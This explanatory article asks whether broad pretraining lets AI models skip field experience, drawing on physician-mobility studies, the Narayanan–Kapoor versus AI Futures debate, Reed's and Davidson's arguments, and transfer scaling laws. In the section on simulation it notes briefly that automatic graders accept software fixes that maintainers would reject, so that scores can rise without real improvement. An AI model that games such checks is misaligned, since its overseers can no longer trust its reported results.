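# Whether Broad Pretraining Lets AI Skip Domain-Specific Deployment Experience

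## Pretraining, deployment and the four things field experience supplies

Large AI models learn from broad collections of text, images and other data before anyone gives them a particular job. A language model's training data can include most medical textbooks, along with journals, treatment guidelines and a great deal of web writing about illness. When a clinic starts using such a model, the model has absorbed more medical writing than any doctor on the staff but has never handled a case there. The question of what it still lacks, and how much that matters, also arises in law, robotics, driving and other fields where people have mostly learned by doing the work.

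Developers of older software could not skip field experience. They wrote rules for each task or, once machine learning arrived, collected training examples for each one. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this history as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new. Language models, for example, have made a translation program almost trivial to build. They doubt that the same holds for work in which errors have serious consequences and conditions are hard to simulate.

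### How a model learns before and after release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, across web pages, textbooks, academic papers and computer code. Learning about kidneys helps it predict the next word in a passage on kidney disease. But the model is trained to produce plausible text, which is not always correct. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. A model with only pretraining may likewise continue an exam question with a wrong answer.

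In post-training, developers train the pretrained model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses marked to show which one people preferred. They may also reward correct answers through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. A model with only pretraining might follow a question about a drug dose with more exam questions, but after post-training it will normally answer.

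In-context learning happens later, while someone is using the model. For example, a receptionist who pastes in three of the clinic's old referral letters and asks for a fourth gets one in the clinic's style. Brown and colleagues defined the term in 2020, and *Nested Learning* (2025) keeps their broad definition, which covers instructions as well as examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change in the process. The letters therefore affect the model's output only while they are in its input.

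Zero-shot use is the same request without the three letters. "Zero" means that the model is given no examples from the new task or place, though its pretraining data may well contain thousands of similar referral letters.

Transfer means better performance on one task because of training on others. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test built to avoid questions leaked into training data, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above the best specialized medical model. Differences in model size make it hard to attribute this gap to broad training. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, about level with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. A general model's training text also includes plenty of medicine, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of its score came from training outside the field.

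Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is available in old records but comes too late for a live warning to help. Better auditing might have caught that flaw. Other shifts can occur without anyone making a mistake, since a clinic's patients may be older or poorer than the people in the data.

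Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) complain in *Learning on the Job* that an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) may therefore work through a difficult request today and start from nothing when the same request comes back tomorrow. Researchers are working on continual learning, which means lasting improvement after release. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) describes a system by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion parameters adjusts its own weights. The test was whether the model could repair a broken version of itself, which is quite different from learning how a particular clinic works.

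### Knowledge, skill, local calibration and earned trust

Deployment experience is what people learn about a task, or about a system doing it, from real use with real consequences. It supplies at least four things, and pretraining bears on each differently.

Knowledge means facts about the domain, such as which drugs interact, what a guideline recommends, and how a disease usually runs. Pretraining is strongest here because so much of this knowledge is in print. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organization knows is tacit, meaning that people use it in their work and have never written it down.

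Skill is the ability to carry a task through. A doctor with skill gets a usable history from a vague patient, orders tests in a sensible sequence and notices when the plan is going wrong. One benchmark helps separate a lack of skill from a lack of facts. In the banking part of τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under rules spread across roughly 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. Tablan and colleagues cite published success rates of around 25% for leading models that have to search for the rules. With the critical documents placed directly in the prompt, the best models reach only about 40%. Missing documents thus account for something like 15 points of a 75-point shortfall, and most of the failures in these results remain even when the models have the documents they need. Newer models will probably do better in both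 conditions.

Local calibration means having the probabilities, thresholds and habits that suit a particular population and set of conditions. A three-week cough calls for a different response where tuberculosis is common than where it is rare, and a doctor can know everything the textbook says about tuberculosis without knowing how common it is in her town.

Earned trust is a record that justifies reliance. Unlike knowledge, skill and calibration, it does not improve the work. A newcomer could be excellent from the first morning and still lack it, because nobody at the hospital yet has grounds to think so.

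### A doctor moves to a new hospital

An experienced cardiologist who accepts a post in another part of the country brings her knowledge with her. She lacks only local facts, such as whom to call at night, and she can ask about those in her first week.

A surgeon who changes hospitals brings most of her skill with her, though perhaps less than one would expect. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a given hospital improved with recent operations there, but not significantly with operations elsewhere. Surgery is teamwork, so some of what looks like personal skill is probably familiarity with particular colleagues and equipment, which a surgeon has to build again after moving.

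For local calibration there is a direct measurement. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, to follow 19,945 cardiologists from 1998 to 2012, of whom 3,089 moved to a different region. He looked at how often each doctor's heart attack patients had a cardiac catheterization, an invasive procedure, within two days of admission. Regions differ a good deal in this. If *O* is the rate in the region a doctor leaves and *D* the rate in the region she joins, her own rate changed on average by

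$$\tfrac{2}{3}(D - O).$$

If a cardiologist typical of a region with a rate of 38% moved to one with a rate of 48%, her own rate would rise from 38% to about 45%. In the version Molitor (2018) later published, the first-year change is 0.6 to 0.8 points for each point of difference between the regions.

The change was immediate, with no further shift in later years. Doctors who moved late in their careers changed about as much as those who moved early. Slow learning from their own patients would have produced a gradual change, and Molitor contrasts his result with a theory in which doctors revise their views as cases accumulate. It seems more likely that a doctor's new colleagues, routines and incentives alter what she does almost from the first day, while about a third of the difference stays with her as personal style.

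However, a doctor who adopts the local rate has only conformed to local custom, which may not suit local patients. Earlier research that Molitor reviews found that regions that use more care often have results little better than other regions, or even worse. Adapting to the patients themselves could take doctors much longer than adapting to custom, and his data cannot show whether it happens at all.

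Trust is the one part of her experience that a doctor cannot bring to a new hospital. Under the *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* rules of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, a hospital must review a doctor's work whenever it grants her a new privilege, meaning permission to give a particular kind of care. Board certification, documented experience and reputation do not exempt her. The review must include evidence from her work at the new hospital. If she sees few patients there, records from elsewhere may supplement that evidence but not replace it. The Joint Commission kept this requirement when it rewrote its hospital standards for 2026 and cut them from 1,551 to 774, according to *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026). Hospitals do not always comply, and Vargas lists missing reviews of newly privileged staff among the ten most common medical-staff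 failings that inspectors recorded in 2025.

Stony Brook University Hospital's *Important Information Regarding Your Clinical Privileges* asks for three evaluations within six months of a doctor starting clinical work. The hospital exempts doctors who trained there within the past year if their program director vouches for them, presumably because it has already watched them work. Three evaluations can easily miss a problem, since a doctor who made a serious error in one case out of ten would get through three cases without such an error 73% of the time (0.9³). The hospital can accept such a short local record because doctors arrive with a licence, years of supervised training and reports from previous employers.

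### The same move for a pretrained model

A model in her place probably has more written knowledge than she does. It lacks the clinic's unwritten knowledge, but so does she on her first day.

A model's skill is harder to predict from its knowledge than a doctor's is. A doctor who can recite the treatment for heart failure has almost always treated patients with it, because medical training combines knowledge with practice, whereas pretraining can teach a model to recite the treatment without any practice. Post-training adds practice at tasks, but a model that can sometimes do a task may not do it reliably (the capability-reliability gap), and it takes trials with real patients to find out whether it does.

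Calibration may be easier than it appears. If cardiologists adjust mainly because their surroundings change, a model could get part of the same benefit within minutes through in-context learning, once someone puts the clinic's protocols and a summary of its patients into the input. But someone has to write this material down, and the model needs it again every time. Cardiologists also learn from colleagues who aren't trying to teach them.

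A store of written lessons outside the model is one way to make such adjustments last. Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells a product of this kind, tried it on the bank tasks with Mistral Large, an open-weight model. After each attempt, the agent wrote itself a short rule for next time. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent that could only search the policy documents. When it also got the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the figure was 2.6 times. These gains are large, but the agents attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so after a correction the store could contain the solution to a task the agent would see again. The experiment is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can use a record of its own work, but much weaker evidence that the lessons would help with new customers.

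The model's position differs most from the doctor's on trust. She keeps her good name as she goes on learning after her review, but a model's record belongs to a particular version. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, note that the usual ways of writing new knowledge into a released model all produce a different file from the one its test reports and certifications describe, so the testing has to start again. Their method keeps the original file exactly recoverable, but they do not claim that the old validation covers the updated model. Leaving the model unchanged does not fully solve the problem, because the clinic changes around it, as Mahajan and Bates (2025) observe in *Clinical artificial intelligence*. An operator therefore has to choose between preserving the model's record and letting the model learn, which puts that record in doubt. The model does have one advantage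 over any doctor, which is that every copy of a version is identical, so a record from one clinic at least describes the same system used in the next, even if the patients differ.

Some writers on medicine would let AI tools earn trust roughly as junior doctors do. *AI-PACE* (2026) takes up a 2025 proposal by Gin and colleagues to assess AI tools under the scheme medical schools use for trainees, in which supervisors decide which activities to entrust to whom. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) would have a hospital ask what evidence is sufficient for the next level of action each time, before it gives a system more independence. Physicians in the focus groups behind *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* wanted to test a tool personally before using it in care, which is close to what hospitals already require of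 a new colleague.

### Three different claims

People who say that broad pretraining lets AI skip field experience may mean any of three things.

They may mean that field experience is unnecessary because the model does as well on its first day as it ever would after long use. To support this, one would have to measure zero-shot performance in the real setting and find that local experience adds nothing worthwhile, which no exam score can show.

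A more modest claim is that a pretrained model needs less field experience. It still improves with use, but it reaches a given standard after, say, a hundred local cases, where an earlier system needed ten thousand. The evidence for this gain in data efficiency is a comparison of learning curves with and without pretraining. Pretraining could greatly reduce the experience needed even in a field where no model is fit for use on arrival.

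Or they may mean that the experience is still necessary but can come from somewhere other than the model's own deployment. Possible sources include archives of past outcomes, the recorded judgments of paid experts, and simulated practice. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example, started with little more than a description of chess and learned by playing against itself. It could get a great deal of experience easily because a chess game inside a computer is a real chess game. Simulated practice in medicine lacks this advantage because a simulated patient is not a real patient.

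The same finding can support one of these claims and count against another, so each claim has to be assessed separately. In the bank tasks, agents with a record of past work did better than agents with the complete policy documents and no such record, which counts against the claim that experience is unnecessary. The experiment did not include a model without pretraining, so it does not show whether pretraining reduced the amount of experience needed. When Tablan and colleagues gave each of two models the lessons that the other had written, both improved on their unaided results, Mistral Large by 22 percentage points and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 by about 7. This supports the claim that experience can come from somewhere else, within the limits of a test that repeats its tasks.

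## The arguments for and against skipping field experience

People mostly argue about field experience as part of a larger dispute over how fast AI will change the world. If AI has to practise for years in each industry, change will be slow even when models are very capable, but if a few days are enough, a capable model could take on most kinds of work soon after its release.

### Why driving took longer than chess

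In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call their history of computing a ladder of generality, and it is tempting to extend the ladder to a system that can do any job out of the box. Their reasons for expecting otherwise in high-stakes work run roughly as follows:

1. A system becomes reliable at a job by doing it under realistic conditions and learning from the results.
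2. If nobody can simulate the job well, realistic conditions means real use.
3. Mistakes in real use are costly, so each round of use can be only somewhat larger than the last.
4. Much of what organizations know is unwritten, and privacy concerns or regulation keep other data away from AI companies, so a system cannot learn every job at once.

They conclude that this loop of use and improvement has to repeat in each sector, and perhaps in each organization for more complex tasks.

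*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article in Transformer, uses AlphaZero and self-driving cars as its main illustration. Both improved through similar feedback loops, but AlphaZero mastered chess through self-play in four hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades. Better software allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anyone, but a car company cannot send bad driving software into heavy traffic to learn from its crashes.

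The limit on how fast each round can grow strongly affects how long the process takes. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 miles on public roads, has to reach 100 million, and spends six months on each round. If it can safely only double its mileage each time, it needs 17 doublings, or eight and a half years, compared with two and a half years if it could grow tenfold each time.

Narayanan and Kapoor connect this to the capability-reliability gap, which they regard as a major obstacle to useful AI agents. Suppose booking a trip takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. It will book about 67% of trips correctly (0.98²⁰), which is good enough for a demonstration but not for a commercial service. To get 98% of trips right, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Booking errors are much less serious than car crashes, but they are still serious enough that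 developers can't simply let agents learn on paying customers. Some failures also arise in conditions that nobody thought to test. The early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

One objection draws on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about methods but not about products. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, yet the systems around those models can still contain about a million lines of hand-written code. This is a fair point about the effort of building applications, but writing code is different from learning in the field.

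It is less clear that unwritten knowledge makes separate loops necessary. Even if a system has to learn something new in every organization, the learning could take an afternoon. Molitor found that cardiologists who move to a new region adopt most of the local practice within a year. They don't repeat their training to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that separate loops "may" be necessary, and they don't estimate how long the second or tenth loop would take. The two decades of work on self-driving cars don't provide an estimate either, because engineers spent much of that time inventing methods that a later project could reuse.

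### The teenage driver

Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Their group forecasts AI progress and wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI becomes vastly more capable within a few years. They point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so driving does not inherently require decades of experience. They suggest that machines have needed more because they learn less from each hour, and that there is no known barrier to machines matching or exceeding human data efficiency. They therefore treat data efficiency as something to forecast, and see no reason it must stay at its current level.

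However, a 16-year-old starting driving lessons has already been awake for nearly 90,000 hours. In that time she has learned to recognize objects, judge speeds and guess whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, and she has probably spent hundreds of hours watching someone else drive. Twenty hours of lessons are about 0.02% of that total. It seems right to count the earlier years as a kind of pretraining and the lessons as a small amount of field experience.

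If so, the example is good evidence that broad experience can make a new skill quick to learn. It is weaker evidence that a learner can manage with little data overall. Dwarkesh Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even at 10 trillion, a model gets 50,000 times as much. People clearly learn language from far less text than models do, but the count leaves out everything a child sees and touches, which is most of what matters for driving.

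Patel also notes that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. This may be a better example than driving, because almost nobody grows up around robot arms. The operator still draws on a lifetime of using her own arms, but that experience transfers to a machine with different joints and no sense of touch.

It is also doubtful that "passable" driving is good enough. Most societies tolerate new drivers crashing more often than experienced ones, but they are unlikely to be as patient with a company that puts thousands of identical copies of a new driver on the road. The system's safety also has to be demonstrated. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trips takes about 3,000 trips without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), however quickly it learned to drive.

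Greater data efficiency may also save less time than expected. If the imaginary car company needed only a tenth as much driving, it would get there in 14 doublings instead of 17, which would take seven years instead of eight and a half. It would save more time if a better driver earned it permission to expand faster. The AI Futures Project would add that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that many doctors already consult chatbots without waiting for their hospitals. This is a reasonable reply about advice, which a doctor can check before acting on it, but it is a weaker argument about cars.

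The example of a teenager learning to drive supports the claim that a pretrained system needs less field experience, but not the claim that it needs none, because even the quickest teenager needs some practice in a car.

### Descriptions of work and records of work

For a learner to be efficient, there has to be something to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks there isn't. His target is the idea that AI could automate AI research inside a data centre and soon afterwards become superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. His argument begins with these premises:

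1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice.
2. For most tasks, the text that models train on contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps of the task itself.
3. Simulated practice cannot fill the gap, because an AI that does not yet understand a task cannot tell whether it is succeeding.

Reed concludes that AI companies will have to get the missing data by deploying their models in the economy or by recreating parts of the economy themselves. A company could, for example, build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. This data wouldn't come from deploying the model, but he expects collecting it to be slow and expensive too.

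The distinction between describing and doing is the most useful part of the essay. Reed compares language models to an AlphaZero that trained on chess commentary instead of games. Such a system would learn what people tend to write about a position, but to play, it needs to know how likely each move is to win. It could learn that from commentary only as far as the commentators understood the game and wrote down what they understood. Computer code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed thinks this is one reason AI has advanced faster in coding than elsewhere.

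This answers the teenage driver example. A learner that gets a hundred times as much from each record is no better off if there are no records. Reed suggests imagining how well AI would write code if the internet had never existed, and says most tasks lack records in the same way now.

His evidence on simulation comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, even though checking is comparatively easy in coding. An isolated laboratory that trained against such a grader could see its scores rise without knowing how much of the improvement was real.

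The claim that relevant data are absent, which Reed calls partly a guess, seems too strong. A great deal of material falls between a pure description and a full record. Surgical case reports give the steps of an operation, what went wrong and how the patient did. Courts publish filings along with the decisions that followed. Reed makes a partial exception for some legal, marketing and communications work. Many other tasks have little useful data rather than none, and greater data efficiency can make up for a small amount.

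Descriptions also help people perform. Someone who has read a recipe usually cooks the dish better the first time than someone who hasn't. In the bank tasks that Tablan and colleagues describe, models did better with the right documents in the prompt, though most of their failures remained.

Reed's own example would be easy to test. He says Claude writes compellingly about the card game Dominion but isn't very good at it, and he expects the same of other games with plenty of published advice. He reports no match results, but a tournament between models and people of known strength would show how large the gap is and whether it shrinks with newer models.

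### Data that exist only after a launch

Reed describes his second argument as more speculative. Whether a product, price or campaign is good depends on how people respond to it. Their preferences are spread among millions of people and show up only in what they do. The data therefore don't exist until somebody offers the product, sets the price or runs the campaign, so an AI company can't buy them beforehand. Reed takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises had it earlier.

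He gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours. He prepares for weeks, but his plans have almost no predictive value after the first five minutes because the other players do things he did not foresee. He also credits Herbie Bradley with the point that the work available in an economy may change as AI takes over parts of it, which would make even good records of past work outdated.

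This seems partly right, since a company can't learn from reading exactly how a competitor will respond to a price cut that nobody has made yet. But people often respond to new things much as they responded to older ones, and companies use surveys and small pilots to predict sales with some success, so a simulation can be useful for practice even if it isn't exact.

Reed's argument also applies to people. An experienced manager can't know in advance how customers will respond to a new product, so she has to launch it to find out. Her experience gives her better first guesses and a better sense of what to do when sales disappoint. The argument shows that anyone would need some trials in the market, but not that an AI would need more of them than she would.

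### Whether a few live trials would be enough

The best reply to Reed comes from Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*. Davidson agrees that trained networks generalize badly. A network that has learned chess is little use at Go, but the same learning algorithm works for both games. Similarly, the transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and the control of agents. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to learn string theory. So if AI researchers, human or artificial, invent a much more efficient way of learning inside a data centre, it will probably work outside as well. The AI could then take on an unfamiliar job by reasoning from general knowledge, trying the job a few times and learning the rest quickly.

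Reed anticipates this and doubts that anyone could tell a good general learning algorithm from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems. Davidson answers that AI will have access to some real tasks, so it can check its progress and try again. They are closer here than their titles suggest, since both think contact with the real world is necessary. They disagree about how much contact, and how varied, would be enough. Davidson also concedes in his title that data bottlenecks will slow things down.

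His examples support a more limited conclusion than he draws. AlphaZero's algorithm carried over from chess to Go, but the program still had to play an enormous number of Go games. It shows that one algorithm can learn many things when practice is as easy to get as it is in a board game. Humans are the better example of learning when trials are few and hard to run, but that again raises the question of how much of that ability they owe to childhood and evolution.

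The number of trials needed depends on how much information each one provides. Suppose a company wants to know which of two sales pitches works better, when in fact one succeeds with 50% of customers and the other with 60%. By the usual statistical standards, it needs nearly 400 customers for each pitch to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the company records only whether each customer bought, a brilliant analyst needs about as many customers as an ordinary one. She can manage with fewer by asking customers why they refused, or by knowing enough about people to have a good idea beforehand which pitch will win.

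An AI should therefore learn a lot from a few live trials when feedback is detailed and immediate. For example, a robot that misses a cup can detect which side it missed on. An AI will learn much less from a few trials when the result is a single yes or no that arrives months later and depends heavily on luck, as with many medical treatments and most business strategy. General reasoning can reduce the number of trials needed in these cases too, but only to the extent that the reasoning is right, and checking that takes more trials.

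Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed combine parts of both views. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they put forward a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. This is close to Reed's view of simulation. But they also think better algorithms will let agents learn continuously from their own experience, and they have founded a company to build such agents. On their view, AI cannot skip field experience but will eventually become good at getting it.

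### Where the disputants stood in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have not conceded the point about data efficiency. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander's reply mostly didn't address their argument. They said many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, a model with all the skill it needs could still have to wait, for example, for a hospital to approve its use.

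In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI speeding up its own development, but they have since given the possibility more attention. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds unless a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written.

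The AI Futures Project moved in the opposite direction on the same day. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

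The speed-up is important evidence about AI research, but it does little to settle whether AI can skip field experience in other fields. An AI company writes its own code, runs its own experiments and sees the results, so its models get field experience in AI research. Reed makes an exception for coding for this reason. He and the forecasters disagree about whether superhuman AI research would lead to expertise in everything else. His view does not seem to have changed, since a narrated version of his essay from August 2026 repeats the central claim. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from November, Davidson still held that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the laboratory would stop rapid self-improvement.

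Even in AI research, real work seems to be harder than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies. It compares the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Since the success rate is the same on both sides, the difference probably has more to do with how messy real work is than with reliability as such. This is evidence against inferring field performance from benchmarks, but it does not show that the models lack field data, since these companies have more of it for this kind of work than anyone else.

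### Observations that would tell the positions apart

Some of the evidence that would separate these views is already within reach, and some depends on data that companies would have to publish.

- **The cost of each new site.** If a system needs about as much local experience in its tenth hospital or city as in its second, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the loops have to run separately. If the amount falls towards zero, they are wrong about that, whatever happened at the first site.
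- **The cost for each new model.** Alexander's view implies that successive models should need fewer real trials to reach the same standard of safety, in most fields. On Reed's view the number should fall mainly where records of the work exist.
- **Advice against records.** Researchers could invent a game, train one model on strategy guides and another on an equal amount of text recording actual play, and have them compete. If the two played equally well, Reed's distinction would matter much less than he thinks.
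- **Improvement without outside data.** Suppose a laboratory makes a model much better at AI research and adds no new data from other industries. Davidson would expect the model to learn unfamiliar jobs from fewer real attempts. Reed would expect higher benchmark scores and little change in results with customers.
- **Forecasts before a launch.** A model could predict the sales of new products before they go on the market. If its predictions came close to the results of small pilots, there would be less in Reed's market argument than he supposes.
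- **The last few percent.** When a system goes from 95% to 99.9% reliability on a real task, it matters whether the gain came from a better general model or from correcting failures seen in use. Developers usually know which it was, but they seldom publish it.
- **Capable systems that nobody uses.** If a system matches experienced professionals in realistic trials and organizations still take years to adopt it, the delay comes from institutions and trust, and more data-efficient learning would do little to shorten it.

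## How pretraining carries over to a new domain

Reed and Davidson disagree about how much exposure to real work a model needs after pretraining. The answer depends partly on what the model learns in pretraining and how much of that is useful in a new domain. Researchers have measured this most carefully in narrow settings, such as moving from English text to computer code or from one set of heart recordings to another.

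### What a model brings with it

A pretrained model comes to a new domain with stored facts, internal features, procedures and the ability to learn from a prompt. It probably uses all four even to draft an ordinary referral letter, but each depends on something different in the new domain.

Stored facts help only if the domain's facts were in the training data and are still true. In a small example from *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026), researchers trained a Finnish language model further on several kinds of text. Its prediction error hardly fell on news articles, probably because the model had already seen them. The error dropped steeply on Finnish legal texts and pathology reports, which suggests that the original training data contained almost nothing like them.

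Features are patterns of activity inside a network that respond to something recurring in the input, such as an edge in a photograph or a negation in a sentence. They carry over when the new inputs are made of similar parts. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) studied this with languages in *ATLAS*. They compared models trained on equal mixtures of two languages with models trained on one, and scored the second language's effect so that zero meant it neither helped nor hurt. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same writing system and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. The second language therefore hurt slightly on average, but less when the two shared letters and pieces of words. A benefit in one direction did not reliably mean a benefit in the other, except between closely related languages.

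Larger models perform better when trained on a broad range of data. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model 1.4 times as large can cover four times as many languages and do equally well in each with 32% less text per language.

Procedures are ways of working that recur in many settings. A programmer reads an error message, guesses the cause, changes one thing and runs the program again, and a mechanic does something similar with an engine. A model can reuse a procedure only if the new domain requires similar steps and the model can see whether each one worked. The training data also has to contain the steps themselves and not only advice about them, which is Reed's distinction between describing and doing.

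Learning from the prompt requires the least from pretraining data, because users can supply missing information when they use the model. This only works if someone has written that information down.

### How much domain data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put a number on the benefit. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some networks started from scratch, while others had first learned to predict English text. The researchers then worked out how much extra Python a network of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to match each pretrained one. When Python was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

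$$D_T = k \cdot D_F^{\alpha} \cdot N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python data used in fine-tuning (further training on the new domain), $N$ is the number of parameters in the network, and $D_T$ is the amount of Python data that pretraining replaced. With data measured in characters, the published constants for transfer from English to Python are $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

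For a network with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the Python in the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times for the same example from their measured curves, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two here.

If the network is ten times larger, $D_T$ rises by a factor of $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4, to about 340 million characters. Getting the same increase from more Python would take about 130 times as much data (the paper rounds this to 100), because $D_F$ has such a small exponent. This is encouraging for a field where each example is expensive, since anyone can use a larger general model but only a few organizations can collect 130 times as many cases.

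The advantage shrinks as domain data accumulates. With ten times as much Python, pretraining would replace only about 1.5 times as much data for the 40-million-parameter network, so the ratio of replaced data to real data would fall from 475 to about 72. Eventually pretraining can do harm, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call "ossification". Small networks with plenty of Python did worse if they had learned English first, and they did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed.

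A formula that multiplies by $D_F$ wrongly gives zero for a model with no domain data, since a model trained only on English can predict some Python. This case matters most to anyone hoping to skip field experience. Hernandez and colleagues got around the problem by setting $D_F$ to a single character. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, they estimated that pretraining on English was worth about 370 million characters of Python before any fine-tuning, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. They offered this as a speculative explanation of why large models learn well from a few examples in the prompt. The explanation assumes that an example in the prompt is worth as much as one used in training, and it extends the formula far beyond the networks they tested.

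They also checked whether the English text had contained some Python. Before fine-tuning, their larger networks performed about as well as one would expect if 0.3% of the text had been Python, so they added that much. If hidden Python had explained the result, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead increased 4.5 times, so most of the original benefit seems to have come from English.

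Closely related data helped less than the researchers had expected. When other programming languages made up half of the pretraining data, the estimated benefit before fine-tuning grew about elevenfold, to 4.1 billion characters, but they concluded that training on Python itself was still much better. By analogy, records from another medical specialty would be useful but a poor substitute for records from one's own.

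### What later studies changed

Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target domain, Python, and one task, predicting text. Researchers have since tested other fields, where the idea that pretraining replaces domain data has held up better than the constants Hernandez and colleagues estimated.

The most direct retest is *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* by Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026). They pretrained more than 120 models on up to 2.3 million electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In one part of the study, they fitted the same formula to six new tasks. Pretraining reduced the fine-tuning data needed for all six. On three tasks with diagnoses close to those in pretraining, the exponent on fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59, so doubling that data at least tripled the amount of data that pretraining replaced. On structural heart disease,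 a more distant task, the exponent was 0.42, so doubling the fine-tuning data increased the amount replaced by only a third.

These results conflict with the 2021 paper in two ways. Hernandez and colleagues interpreted a small exponent on fine-tuning data as a sign that two domains are close, whereas Li and colleagues found large exponents for close tasks. The 2021 paper also found that larger models saved relatively more data, but in the ECG study they saved relatively less. An exponent above 1 cannot hold for long, because it implies that each new case adds more to the benefit of pretraining than the one before. It may describe only the early part of the curve, where a network of this type learns very little from scratch.

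Even when pretraining greatly reduces the data needed, it does not always produce a better final model. Li and colleagues also compared published ECG models and found that pretraining added little on one of the close tasks when the full local dataset was available. The best pretrained model scored 0.969 and the best model without pretraining scored 0.962, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

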